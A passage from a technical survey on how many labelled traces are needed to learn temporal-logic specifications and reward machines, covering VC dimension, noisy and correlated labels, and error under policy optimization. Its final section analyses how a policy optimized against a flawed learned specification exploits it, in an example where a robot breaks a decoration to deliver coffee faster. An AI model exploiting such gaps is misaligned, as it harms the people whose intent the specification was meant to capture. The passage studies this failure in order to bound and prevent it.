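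A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same letter, and it accepts a trace if at least one path leads to an accepting state. In an automaton with n states and k letters, each combination of a state and a letter involves n yes-or-no choices, one for each possible next state. Ishigami and Tani show that the VC dimension is of order n². Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues (2021) quote an explicit version of this result in *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length*, which puts the dimension between (k − 1)n² and kn². For five states and eight letters, that is between 175 and 200, compared with at most 97 for deterministic automata. Nondeterministic automata can sometimes express a rule with far fewer states, which may offset their larger dimension. Kjos-Hanssen and colleagues prove that the growth can remain quadratic even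 if all traces have the same length, so fixing the length of an episode does not generally prevent quadratic growth.

Ishigami and Tani also consider the class of automata for which letter order does not matter. This class has a VC dimension of only (1 + o(1))n, whatever the number of letters. The office-robot target is not in this class, because getting coffee after visiting the office does not count as a delivery.

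### Smaller classes for structured tasks

Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022), in *Automata Cascades*, reduce the number of examples needed by building automata from small components. In a cascade, each component reads the external input and the outputs of the components before it. The simplest useful component is a flip-flop, which stores one bit and can set, reset or keep it. Cascades of flip-flops can express every LTLf formula.

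The office-robot target needs three flip-flops. The first records whether the robot has already picked up coffee or broken a decoration. The second records whether the robot picked up coffee while the first was still unset. The third records a visit to the office with coffee. Each flip-flop reads only a few of the available signals. Choosing which ones adds a term that grows logarithmically with the number of signals, so extra propositions increase that term only slightly.

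Cascades can also represent a task with fewer states than a single automaton. Ronca and colleagues describe an agent that must collect wood, iron and fire, or else steel, before it uses a factory to build a bridge. A single automaton must track which materials the agent has collected, so its number of states grows exponentially with the number of subtasks. A suitable class of cascades needs one component per subtask, and the sample size grows only with the square of the number of subtasks. If the agent must collect specified quantities of each material, replacing three of the flip-flops with counters gives a cascade equivalent to an automaton with over 700 states.

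The reduction in sample complexity depends on the designer choosing a class of components that suits the task. The result also covers only the number of examples, and Ronca and colleagues leave an algorithm for learning cascades to future work.

Restricting formulas can have a similar effect. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) considers formulas for infinite runs that have no two-argument temporal operators and at most a fixed number of other two-argument operators. Any chain of F and G operators is equivalent to one with at most two of them. In a standard form that uses this fact, the number of formulas with up to k nodes is polynomial in k and in the number of propositions. The Occam bound therefore grows with the logarithm of k, rather than in proportion to k as it does for unrestricted formulas.

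### Templates for real-valued signals

Engineers often specify the behaviour of physical systems in signal temporal logic (STL). *Video2STL* (2026) describes STL as applying temporal operators, each with a time window, to real-valued signals such as a robot's speed or its distance from the nearest person. For example, the formula F_[0,5] (g > 0.5) requires the signal g to exceed 0.5 at some moment in the first five seconds. Here, a trace is a recording of these signals over one run.

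A template is an STL formula with some of its thresholds or times left open. Specification mining fills in these values from recorded runs, which in *Video2STL* are expert demonstrations of locomotion. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) calculates the VC dimension of such templates to determine how many runs mining requires.

The template "always g > α" has VC dimension 1. A trace satisfies it if the lowest value of g in the trace is above α. (If g has no lowest value, its greatest lower bound is used instead.) If two traces have lowest values 0.4 and 0.7, any α that accepts the first also accepts the second, so no α can accept only the first.

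Blohm extends this to templates of the form "always, if ψ holds, then g₁ > α₁ and … and g_r > α_r", where ψ has no open parameters. Each trace reduces to r numbers, which are the lowest values of each g_i while ψ holds. The VC dimension is at most r. One such template, from earlier work on driving data, requires the speed to be at most α whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. Its VC dimension is 1, however the speed varies.

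### A template that can shatter any number of traces

The template "eventually within τ, g > α", or F_[0,τ] (g > α), has only two open parameters, but Blohm proves that its dimension is infinite. Three traces are enough to show the idea. Divide time into three slots, and let g have these values:

| Trace | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
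| C | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Each signal's values in a slot are higher than all its values in earlier slots, but the order of the traces changes from slot to slot. If τ ends in slot 2 and α is 2.3, the template accepts only B and C, because A has not exceeded 2.1 by then, while B has reached 2.9 and C has reached 2.5. If τ ends in slot 3 and α is 3.3, it accepts only A and C. Other choices of τ and α give the remaining six labellings, so the template shatters the three traces.

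Blohm's proof uses n traces and gives each of their n! orderings its own time slot. For any subset of the traces, there is a slot in which its members all lie above the other traces. Ending τ in that slot and setting α to the highest value among the other traces accepts exactly that subset. If signals can change arbitrarily fast, any number of slots fits into a run of any duration, so the VC dimension is unbounded.

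The construction needs fewer than n! slots. For a given τ, raising α removes traces in a fixed order, so each τ can produce at most one accepted set of any given size. Shattering n traces requires producing every subset of size ⌊n/2⌋, which takes at least C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) slots. A classical result about chains of subsets shows that this number is also enough. Ten traces need 252 slots, and 20 traces need 184,756.

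A template with even one open time can have infinite VC dimension. In Blohm's example, the template requires g to equal 1 at exactly time τ. Each trace has a different prime r, and its g equals 1 at the times 1/r, 1/(2r), 1/(3r) and so on, and 0 otherwise. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, τ = 1/6 accepts the first two traces and rejects the third. In general, the template accepts exactly the traces in a chosen subset when τ is 1 divided by the product of their primes.

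Some practical safety rules also have infinite dimension. Blohm proves this for "at some moment, g₁ > α₁ and g₂ > α₂", even though it has no open times. One signal can act as a clock, so its threshold plays the role of τ. Negating a template only swaps acceptance and rejection, so it doesn't change the dimension. The rule "whenever the robot moves faster than α₁, it stays at least α₂ from people" therefore also has infinite dimension if both α₁ and α₂ are open. If the designer fixes α₁, the dimension drops to 1.

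### Limiting how often signals change

These constructions require signals with an ever-growing number of changes. Blohm rules them out by assuming bounded variability, meaning that each signal is piecewise constant with at most ζ pieces. Signals that a simulator records at regular intervals satisfy this assumption if one treats the value as constant between samples.

Determining whether g exceeds α at some moment up to τ then takes only finitely many checks. The answer is yes if at least one piece starts by time τ and has a value above α. "Always" and "until" can be expanded into similar checks, so any template becomes a fixed combination of inequalities.

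Blohm then applies a theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*. If a rule has r open parameters, and one can evaluate it with a fixed Boolean combination of q polynomial inequalities of degree at most c, its dimension is at most

2r log₂(8e · c · q)

Each choice of parameters is a point in r-dimensional space. For a given trace, each of the q inequalities divides this space along a surface. N traces therefore produce up to Nq surfaces, and the number of regions between them grows roughly like (Nq)^r. All points in one region give the N traces the same labels, so shattering the traces requires at least 2^N regions. As N increases, 2^N soon exceeds the number of regions available, so large sets of traces cannot be shattered.

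Counting the inequalities in the expanded template gives Blohm's general formula:

dimension ≤ 2r log₂( 8e( (a + 3)ζ + (4b − 3)ζ² ) )

Here r counts the open thresholds and times, a is the number of distinct inequalities in the original template, and b ≥ 1 is the number of temporal operators. The ζ² term arises because "until" compares pairs of moments and one temporal operator may contain another. The dimension grows linearly with r but only logarithmically with ζ. Ronca and colleagues find a similar logarithmic dependence on trace length for cascades whose components read real-valued inputs.

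The formula applies to every template, but it can be very loose. For "eventually within τ, g > α" with ζ = 500, it gives a bound of 89. If all traces share the same 500 sampling times, τ has only 500 meaningfully different values, and the argument about subsets shows that the dimension is exactly 11, because C(11, 5) = 462 is below 500 and C(12, 6) = 924 is above it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Blohm's sample-size formula then requires about 2,900 traces instead of about 28,000.

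### Sample sizes for mined templates

To convert a dimension d into a number of traces, Blohm finds the smallest integer m that satisfies

m ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · ( ln(1/δ) + d ln(2m) − ln(1 − e^(−εm/8)) )

This is the inequality from the proof with two samples, except that it keeps track of the constants and m appears on both sides. The thesis applies it to templates from earlier work on specification mining, with δ = 0.01:

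| Template | Limit on pieces, ζ | Bound on dimension | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most α in a turn | none | 1 | 320 | 3,919 | 46,294 |
| Steering angle falls to α within a fixed delay | 13,205 | 68 | 21,022 | 259,533 | 3,080,748 |
| The same template | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 164 | 55,070 | 668,853 | 7,854,135 |
| Twelve open thresholds and times | 10⁶ | 1,161 | 460,163 | 5,428,325 | 62,467,182 |

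The thesis prints 3,808,748 for the delay template at ε = 0.001, but its formula gives 3,080,748. For ζ, the first delay template row uses the number of samples in each recording, and the second uses the recording's length in nanoseconds. This change increases ζ by a factor of more than 16 million but raises the dimension bound only from 68 to 164.

The bounds for the delay template, however, are much too high. The template requires the steering angle to fall to α or below within 0.12 seconds whenever the torque is zero or negative. Its only open parameter is α, and raising α can only make the template easier to satisfy. The sets of accepted traces are therefore nested, as they are for "always g > α", and the dimension is 1. This holds even for signals without bounded variability, for which Blohm suggests, without a proof, that the dimension is infinite. At ε = 0.1, 320 traces are enough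 instead of 21,022.

Even 320 is conservative for a template with a single threshold. If the miner chooses the strictest threshold that all sampled traces satisfy, a direct argument like the one for the robot's closest approach gives 44.

Blohm also mined two templates from a simulated cart-pole system, in which a trained controller moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 500 time steps. One template requires the pole's angle and the cart's position to stay within two unspecified limits throughout. Its dimension is 2, and the formula gives 6,824 traces for ε = δ = 0.01. The other requires the system to recover after a disturbance, so whenever the angle or position exceeds its outer limit, both must return to within narrower limits in time τ. This template has four thresholds and one time parameter. Its dimension bound is 247, and the required sample is 1,038,007 traces.

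At about 50 simulated runs per second, the smaller sample takes just over two minutes and the larger one almost six hours. No person has to label these runs, because the miner treats them all as examples of normal behaviour. Labelling a million runs by hand would be infeasible.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a similar VC bound to certify barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones. Its formula would give 11,290 samples for a class of dimension 2 at the same ε and δ, so Blohm's bound is somewhat tighter.

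### A one-sided guarantee

Blohm's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every filled-in version of a template that is true on all the sampled traces is false on a new trace with probability below ε. Because the guarantee covers all versions at once, the miner can choose the thresholds after looking at the data, and can choose more than one version.

This guarantee requires fewer traces than estimating how often a specification fails. With the standard Chernoff bound in the thesis, estimating the failure rate of a single fixed specification to within 0.01 takes about 159,000 traces at δ = 0.01, compared with 6,824 for all versions of the two-threshold cart-pole template. But the guarantee applies only to versions that do not fail on any sampled trace.

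The guarantee also limits only how often the mined specification rejects normal behaviour. Suppose a robot should always stay more than 0.5 metres from people, and it does so in every recorded run. The specification "always stay more than 0 metres away" is true on all of these runs, so it passes however many are recorded, but it would also accept a run in which the robot comes within a centimetre of someone.

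Miners try to avoid such loose specifications by choosing the strictest parameters that fit. The simpler cart-pole template has a unique strictest choice, but the recovery template does not, because tightening one parameter may require loosening another, so Blohm set some of its parameters by hand. The strictest choice also depends on the recorded runs. If the robot never came closer than two metres, the strictest specification would forbid many acceptable runs at one metre, and the sample would contain no evidence of the mistake.

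Training on both positive and negative labels gives a two-sided guarantee. For a fixed target, the disagreement sets of a class have the same VC dimension as the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of the same size therefore includes a trace from every disagreement set whose probability is at least ε. A specification that fits all the labels then has error below ε, counting both false acceptances and false rejections. As with the demonstrator who steers around every decoration, though, a specification that allows near-collisions can have zero error if the traces come from a careful robot that never has one.

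## What the bounds assume about the examples and labels

The figure of 369 traces for 5.1 million formulas rests on six assumptions. The traces are independent. They come at random from one distribution D, so nobody picks which ones to label. D produces both acceptable and unacceptable traces. Every label is correct, the target lies in the class, and the class does not depend on the labels. Human-guided refinement can violate all six. Most violations can be repaired with extra labels, but a few change what is guaranteed. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below are for the same 5.1 million formulas, with ε = δ = 0.05.

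### Correlated traces

The proof multiplies m probabilities to get (1 − ε)^m, which is valid only if the traces are independent. Steps within a trace may depend on each other, because the bound counts traces, not steps. Independence can fail when someone cuts one long recording into many traces, or when successive runs share a starting position, an arrangement of decorations or a human operator.

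If each trace after the first repeats the previous one with probability λ and is otherwise a fresh draw from D, a bad specification that fits one trace fits the next with probability up to 1 − (1 − λ)ε. With λ = 0.9, only one trace in ten is a fresh draw on average, so the bound rises from 369 traces to about 3,700.

Dependence between traces increases the number needed more for estimating an error rate than for finding a counterexample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m bounded observations strays from its expected value. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, extend it to Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the past only through the one before. Their bound multiplies the exponent by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), where λ now measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state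 fades. At λ = 0.9, an estimate needs 19 times as many traces as it would if they were independent. Fan and colleagues use the repeating model above to prove that no smaller factor works in general. The factor is 19 rather than 10 because some traces recur far more often than others, which distorts an average but only wastes labels in a search for a single counterexample.

λ is usually unknown. An older approach, which *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces to Yu in 1994, divides the sequence into nearly independent blocks and uses the number of effective blocks as the sample size, but this requires knowing how long the blocks should be. In *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, Karagulyan and Alquier (2025) estimate the dependence from the data when the chain has finitely many states. They warn that a bound based on an assumed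 constant is wrong if the true constant is worse. Their own bound also includes a prior over hypotheses, chosen in advance, which takes the place of the description length.

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a bound in which the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its past is added to the sample size instead of multiplying it. The bound requires a very small training error on nearly all the data, an essentially low-dimensional data distribution and a stronger condition on the dependence between examples.

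In *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, Banerjee and Alquier (2026) study data with visible breaks that divide them into independent cycles, with arbitrary dependence inside each cycle. They show that n observations with a mean cycle length of c are about as informative as n/c independent ones, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. If somebody rearranges the building after every 20 runs on average, 400 runs may be no more informative than about 20 independent ones. The easiest fix is probably to reset everything at random before each run, so that every trace is its own cycle.

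In the refinement loop there is another kind of dependence, because earlier labels shape the policy that produces later traces. This costs no extra labels but changes the quantity that the bound limits. Let e_i be the probability that a specification errs on trace i, given everything that happened before. The probability that it fits every trace even though e_1 + … + e_m is at least S is at most e^(−S). With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent specification in H therefore satisfies

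e_1 + … + e_m ≤ ln|H| + ln(1/δ)

Suppose the 369 traces came from nine successive policies, 41 from each. The error averaged over the nine policies is at most 5%, but the error under the latest policy could be as high as 45%.

### Traces that a person chooses

The trace that ruled out the office-robot rival was an accepted trace with one broken decoration added. People often teach this way. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 online workers to teach four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings that did or did not match. They wrote 1 to 13 strings per pattern, and many of the non-matching ones were small edits of matching ones. Ouyang and Frank note that such examples are neither independent nor exchangeable, since their order carries information too.

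The proof fails at its first step when a person picks the traces. That step assumes that each label has at least an ε chance of contradicting a bad specification, but this chance can be zero if, for instance, the person never thinks about decorations.

Well-chosen examples can still teach much faster than random ones. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) gives the example of teaching "even numbers" with {2, 18, 202} or with {2, 2, 2}. Both sets are equally likely as random draws, but the second suggests "the number 2". The paper describes a model in which a teacher picks data d for a concept h with probability proportional to P_Learner(h | d)^α, so a larger α means a more deliberate teacher. A learner can use this model to infer the concept from the teacher's choices. Ouyang and Frank built such a learner to choose among three candidate patterns, and in some settings its accuracy was 80%, against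 25% for a learner that treated the same strings as random. The gain depends on assuming that the teacher is helpful, which is an assumption about a person rather than about D.

Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ask when a finite set of labelled traces fits only one formula, up to equivalence. A learner that fits such a set has zero error under every distribution, so the guarantee doesn't depend on probability. For p ∧ X p, in a language with only X and ∧, three traces are enough: {p}, {p} is accepted, while { }, {p} and {p}, { } are rejected. But most fragments of the logic, including every fragment with U, contain formulas that no finite set of finite traces can identify. For example, no finite set separates p from all the formulas p ∨ X^n p, because n can always exceed the length of the longest trace.

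A limit on size removes this obstacle because it leaves only finitely many rivals, and one trace is enough to exclude each. The number of traces can still be large. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that the number of examples a teacher needs can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than the VC dimension. For example, a class might contain "accept everything" and, for each of a million traces, the rule that rejects only that trace. Its VC dimension is 1, but teaching "accept everything" requires all million traces.

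Chosen samples can also make the computation easier. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) describes a result by Oncina and García for RPNI, an algorithm that learns automata by merging states. For every automaton there is a sample of polynomial size that makes RPNI return the smallest equivalent automaton, even if the training set contains other correct examples. The hardness results for small automata concern arbitrary samples, so they are consistent with this result.

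A teacher can combine chosen and random traces without losing the guarantee. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) suggests drawing the pool at random and having the teacher label only a subset that implies all the other labels. The learner then effectively has a random labelled sample, so the usual bound applies. The teacher can also start with any traces they like and draw random ones afterwards. If the chosen traces leave 1,000 of the 5.1 million formulas, 199 random traces are then enough, instead of 369.

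Programs also select traces. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), as in the work of Xu and colleagues, the program learns a new reward machine whenever a run appears to contradict the current one. These counterexamples are not a random sample of runs, so to use a PAC bound, the program would have to keep the other runs too and check the final machine against all the runs.

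### Demonstrations without rejected traces

Often a person only demonstrates the task, so all the examples are positive. Göbl (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, observes that the candidate rules then range from one that accepts everything to one that accepts only the demonstrations. A learner that minimizes size will return the rule that accepts everything. The Occam bound still holds for this learner but, as with mined templates, it limits only false rejections.

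Something else has to favour stricter rules. One method takes the strictest formula within a size limit. Göbl instead uses minimum description length, which minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here H is a single hypothesis and D is the data. The first term is the length of the formula in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to reproduce the demonstrations given the formula. Göbl's method recovered a range of properties from 50 traces and the complete benchmark from 1,000, whereas two earlier evaluations used 10,000 and up to 50,000 traces.

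The office robot shows both the appeal of this method and its weakness. There are 4,096 traces with four steps over f, g and n. If a formula accepts A of them, it takes log₂ A bits to pick out each demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator never breaks a decoration, and code the formulas at four bits per symbol as before:

| Formula | Bits for formula | Traces accepted | Total, 5 demonstrations | Total, 20 demonstrations |
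|---|---|---|---|---|
| f ∨ ¬f (accept everything) | 12 | 4,096 | 72.0 | 252.0 |
| F(f ∧ F g) (rival) | 20 | 3,328 | 78.5 | 254.0 |
| ¬n U (f ∧ F g) (target) | 24 | 2,480 | 80.4 | 249.5 |
| G ¬n ∧ F(f ∧ F g) | 32 | 208 | 70.5 | 186.0 |

After 20 demonstrations, the target scores higher than both the rival and the formula that accepts everything, even with no rejected traces. But the last formula, which forbids breaking decorations at any time, outscores the target by a wide margin, and more demonstrations widen the gap. The calculation assumes that demonstrations are drawn uniformly from the acceptable traces. If they were, about 92% would include a broken decoration, and the overly strict formula would soon be ruled out. A careful person avoids breaking decorations, so the learner mistakes a habit for a requirement. This mistake is a cautious one, but the learner could just as easily infer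 that coffee must come at the second step.

Maximum-entropy methods use a more detailed model of the demonstrator. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, start from the problem that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the specification with some probability and otherwise acts as randomly as possible, and they choose the specification with the highest product of prior probability and likelihood. In the simplest case, the environment has no randomness and every trace is equally available. If the demonstrator then satisfies the specification with probability p, and a fraction q of all traces satisfies it, each successful demonstration is p/q times as likely as under "accept everything", so the gain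 is largest for specifications that are hard to satisfy by accident.

This approach can learn from failed demonstrations because it models the environment too. If wind blows a robot off course, its attempts to correct course still reveal its goal. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) identifies automata from one or two demonstrations. In the paper's example, a robot slips into water, then detours to a drying tile before heading for a charger. The program looks for paths whose labels, if changed, would make this behaviour less surprising, then finds small automata that fit the conjectured labels.

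Those conjectured labels cannot count towards m because nobody observed them. The PAC guarantee also holds for every D, while these methods rely on a particular demonstrator model and prior. If either is wrong, more demonstrations can make the learner more confident in the wrong specification.

### Wrong labels and targets outside the class

If a single label is wrong, the target may not fit the sample. It may also not fit if it depends on a proposition missing from the vocabulary, because two runs with identical traces can then receive opposite labels. In either case, the proof for consistent learners no longer applies, and the learner must return a specification that contradicts some labels.

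Let the training error of h be the fraction of the m labels that it contradicts. For a specification fixed in advance, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, applied to observations that are 0 or 1, gives

Pr[|training error − true error| > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2ε²m)

The union bound multiplies the right-hand side by |H|. The result is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

For 5.1 million formulas this is 19.13 / 0.005, or 3,827 traces, compared with 369 in the consistent case. With 3,827 traces, there is at least a 95% probability that every formula's training error is within 0.05 of its true error. The ε² appears because it takes more data to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one than to detect that an error rate is not zero.

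The formula with the lowest training error may then have a true error up to 0.10 higher than the best in the class, because training error may understate its true error by 0.05 and overstate the best formula's by 0.05. Reducing this maximum gap to 0.05 takes 15,307 traces. True error here is the rate of disagreement with new labels from the same source, not with the rule the person has in mind.

Random mistakes allow a stronger conclusion. Angluin and Laird studied them in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), assuming that the target lies in the class and that each label is wrong independently with probability at most η, which is below 1/2. They proved that it is enough to choose the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest labels, given

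m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

At noise rate η, a specification with error e contradicts a noisy label with probability η + e(1 − 2η). Noise therefore multiplies the difference in contradiction rates between good and bad specifications by 1 − 2η.

For a known finite class, a direct comparison with the target gives a much smaller number. A bad specification can match as many labels as the target only if at least half of the labels in its disagreement set are wrong. A standard Chernoff argument bounds the probability of this, and the union bound then gives

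m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(√(1 − η) − √η)²)

which becomes the consistent-case bound when η = 0.

| Share of wrong labels | Angluin and Laird's bound | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,307 | 369 |
| 6.6% | 20,317 | 733 |
| 20% | 42,520 | 1,845 |
| 40% | 382,673 | 18,255 |

The 6.6% is the average share of labels that Ouyang and Frank's teachers got wrong. At that rate, noise only about doubles the number of traces needed if the mistakes are random, but human mistakes may not be. If the person consistently overlooks broken decorations, the labels will match the rival formula exactly, and the learner will return that formula with zero training error. Finding the formula that contradicts the fewest labels can also be computationally intractable, as Angluin and Laird showed for the general problem.

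Recent learners of formulas and reward machines tolerate several kinds of noise. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, let the user set the fraction of traces that a formula may misclassify. Parać and colleagues allow for sensors that sometimes miss a proposition or report a false one. Their program minimizes the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example the rules do not cover. They still assume that the robot learns for certain whether it has completed the task.

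Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, consider noisy rewards, with which ordinary learners find either no consistent machine or a very large one that fits the noise. They instead let each transition output a distribution of rewards, and prove that their method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, though this does not bound the error after m traces. The method needs a known bound on the noise, and rewards with different averages must be far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise.

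*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the traces themselves. It replaces each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k proposition values, and requires a formula to classify at least one trace in the group correctly. In the paper's experiments this recovered formulas closer to the true ones, but the tolerance also discards evidence. In the office example, trace 5 ({n}, {f}, { }, {g}, rejected) excluded the rival. With k = 1, its group includes {n}, { }, { }, {g}, which the rival rejects for lack of coffee, so the rival fits all five labels again.

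### A class that grows after failures

Designers often extend the class after a failure. Raha and colleagues describe a robot that must visit an office and later a waste container, for which F(o ∧ F X c) fits the first two traces. Two further rejected traces show the robot entering a wet area, and the learner has to add a clause:

F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w

In their example, w is in the vocabulary from the start. If the designer instead added w only after watching these failures, counting only the formulas over the final vocabulary would make the bound too small. With other failures, the designer would have added a different proposition, so the effective class includes every formula over every vocabulary the designer might have ended up with.

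Adding operators to the language has the same effect. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon show that the three traces that identify p ∧ X p no longer identify it once the language includes "or", because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q also fits them.

A description-length bound can account for such additions if the designer fixes a code for them beforehand. Suppose the code uses a list of 1,000 possible propositions. Naming one takes 10 bits, and recording that the designer added it takes another two. At four bits per symbol, the longer formula takes 36 bits with w in the original vocabulary and 48 bits with w added later, which raises the bound from 559 traces to 726. Without a list, the code has to encode the detector itself. A 500-character program at eight bits per character would add 4,000 bits to the description and about 55,000 traces to the bound.

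The alternative is to fix the new vocabulary and draw a fresh sample. The ordinary bound is then valid again, but the old labels no longer count toward the sample size it requires. If the list of candidates is short, including the extra bits in the bound usually takes fewer new labels, as long as the raw recordings still exist and a program can check them for w.

Each revision also uses up part of δ. A designer who may stop after any round can allot δ/(k(k + 1)) to round k, as in the scheme for unknown formula sizes. By the tenth round, this adds about 94 traces to the bound.

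### The source of the traces

All these bounds limit error under the distribution that supplied the examples, which may be D, an average over successive policies, or the distribution produced by a demonstrator's habits. Extra labels can compensate for noise, correlation and a larger class, but labels for examples from one distribution do not bound error under another without an assumption connecting the two. Training a policy to satisfy the learned specification changes the distribution of traces.

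## How policy optimization changes the probability of an error

A specification can have an error far below 5% on random traces and still misjudge every trace that an optimized policy produces. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers the assumption that training and test examples share one distribution the most serious drawback of PAC theory. He compares PAC learning to a student cramming for an exam by solving last year's problems. Policy optimization creates a worse mismatch than an unfamiliar exam, because the training algorithm uses the learned specification to choose the new traces, so any mistake in the specification influences that choice.

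### The argument in four steps

Let h be the learned specification and Δ the set of traces on which h and the target disagree. D(Δ) is the probability of Δ under the example distribution D, and P is the distribution of traces under the optimized policy.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled sample, D(Δ) ≤ ε. This is all that the PAC bound guarantees.
2. The training algorithm chooses a policy after the learner has returned h, and it favours traces that h accepts. The new traces therefore come from P, which depends on h and usually differs from D.
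3. If no trace is more than C times as likely under P as under D, the error under P is at most Cε.
4. If no such C exists, the error under P can be 1, however small ε is.

Step 3 follows from adding up the probabilities of the traces in Δ:

P(Δ) = Σ_{w∈Δ} P(w) ≤ Σ_{w∈Δ} C · D(w) = C · D(Δ) ≤ Cε

The smallest possible C is the largest ratio of P's density to D's. The proof works for any P, even one chosen with full knowledge of h and the labels. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some P reaches it. One such P multiplies D by C inside Δ and scales it down evenly everywhere else, so that the total stays at 1. Its error is exactly C · D(Δ), as long as that product is at most 1.

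For step 4, suppose the environment is deterministic and some policy can produce a false accept w that D never produces. No sample from D contains w, so no label can reveal the mistake. A policy that produces w in every run satisfies h with probability 1, so it is optimal for h, but its error is 1. This can also happen when the density ratio is finite. If w has probability one in a billion under D, a sample of 369 traces will almost certainly miss it, and the same policy still has an error of 1.

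Optimized policies tend to produce large density ratios because they concentrate on few traces. Parac and colleagues warn that an agent may collect successful traces along only one path and never record the failures and alternative routes that a learner needs.

### A shortcut across a decoration

In this example, the office robot starts in a corner of a room three cells wide and two deep. The next cell in its row holds a decoration, and the cell after that holds the coffee machine. The other row is empty. A corridor leads from the coffee machine to the office, six moves away. At each of ten steps, the robot moves in one of four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Delivering coffee takes eight steps if the robot crosses the decoration and all ten if it goes around.

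Suppose the examples come from a robot that moves at random, so that all 4^10 = 1,048,576 action sequences are equally likely. Of these, 195 deliver coffee after breaking the decoration, and one delivers it with the decoration intact. The rival formula F(f ∧ F g), which ignores decorations, therefore has an error of 195 in 1,048,576, or about 0.02%.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal this. If the learner has settled on the rival, there is a 93% probability that another 369 random runs contain no false accept. Roy and Huang add a certification step, in which the learner freezes its final formula and a person labels fresh traces from a declared distribution. The rival would pass certification on 60 random runs with probability 99%. The certificate would be correct, because the rival's error under the declared distribution is below 5%.

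If we train a policy on the rival, with a reward of 1 for a delivery and a discount that favors earlier rewards, the optimal policy crosses the decoration every time. Its error is 100%, more than 5,000 times the error under random movement. A policy trained on the target would take the detour.

To guarantee an error of at most 5% under every policy, the Occam bound requires about 387 million labeled random traces for the class of 5.1 million formulas with δ = 0.05. A deterministic policy performs one action sequence with probability 1, while the random robot performs it with probability 4^(−10). If no other sequence yields the same trace, the density ratio is 4^10, so ε has to be 0.05/4^10.

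That is 369 times the number of possible runs. Labelling every possible run once would take about a million labels and leave no error, so the ratio bound is not useful for planning data collection here. It does show how little 369 random labels guarantee about an optimized policy.

### Milder optimization

Full optimization is the extreme case. Suppose instead that the policy reproduces D but somebody discards every run that h rejects. The remaining traces follow D restricted to the accepted ones, so each of them becomes 1/D(accepted) times as likely as before. The error is then at most

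ε / D(accepted)

If ε = 0.01 and h accepts 2% of traces, half of the accepted traces can be false accepts. Filtering random runs in the office through the rival formula leaves 196 action sequences, and 195 of them break the decoration first. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), are agents that deliberately limit their optimization in a similar way.

Best-of-n selection draws n independent traces from D and keeps the one with the highest score, such as the fastest delivery that h accepts. However the score works, the selected trace can lie in Δ only if at least one of the n traces does. The error is therefore at most

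1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

With ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

Another common restraint limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from D. This is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the density ratio. To turn it into a bound on the error, let p = P(Δ) and q = D(Δ), and sort all traces into two groups, those in Δ and the rest. Grouping traces never increases the divergence, so

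KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative, the entropy is at most ln 2, and q is at most ε. Hence KL ≥ p ln(1/ε) − ln 2, or

P(Δ) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

For KL = 2 and ε = 0.001, this limit is 2.693/6.908, or about 0.39. Solving the two-group inequality numerically lowers the limit only to 0.386, and some distributions reach that value.

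The next table shows how much additional labels help in each case, again for 5.1 million formulas and δ = 0.05.

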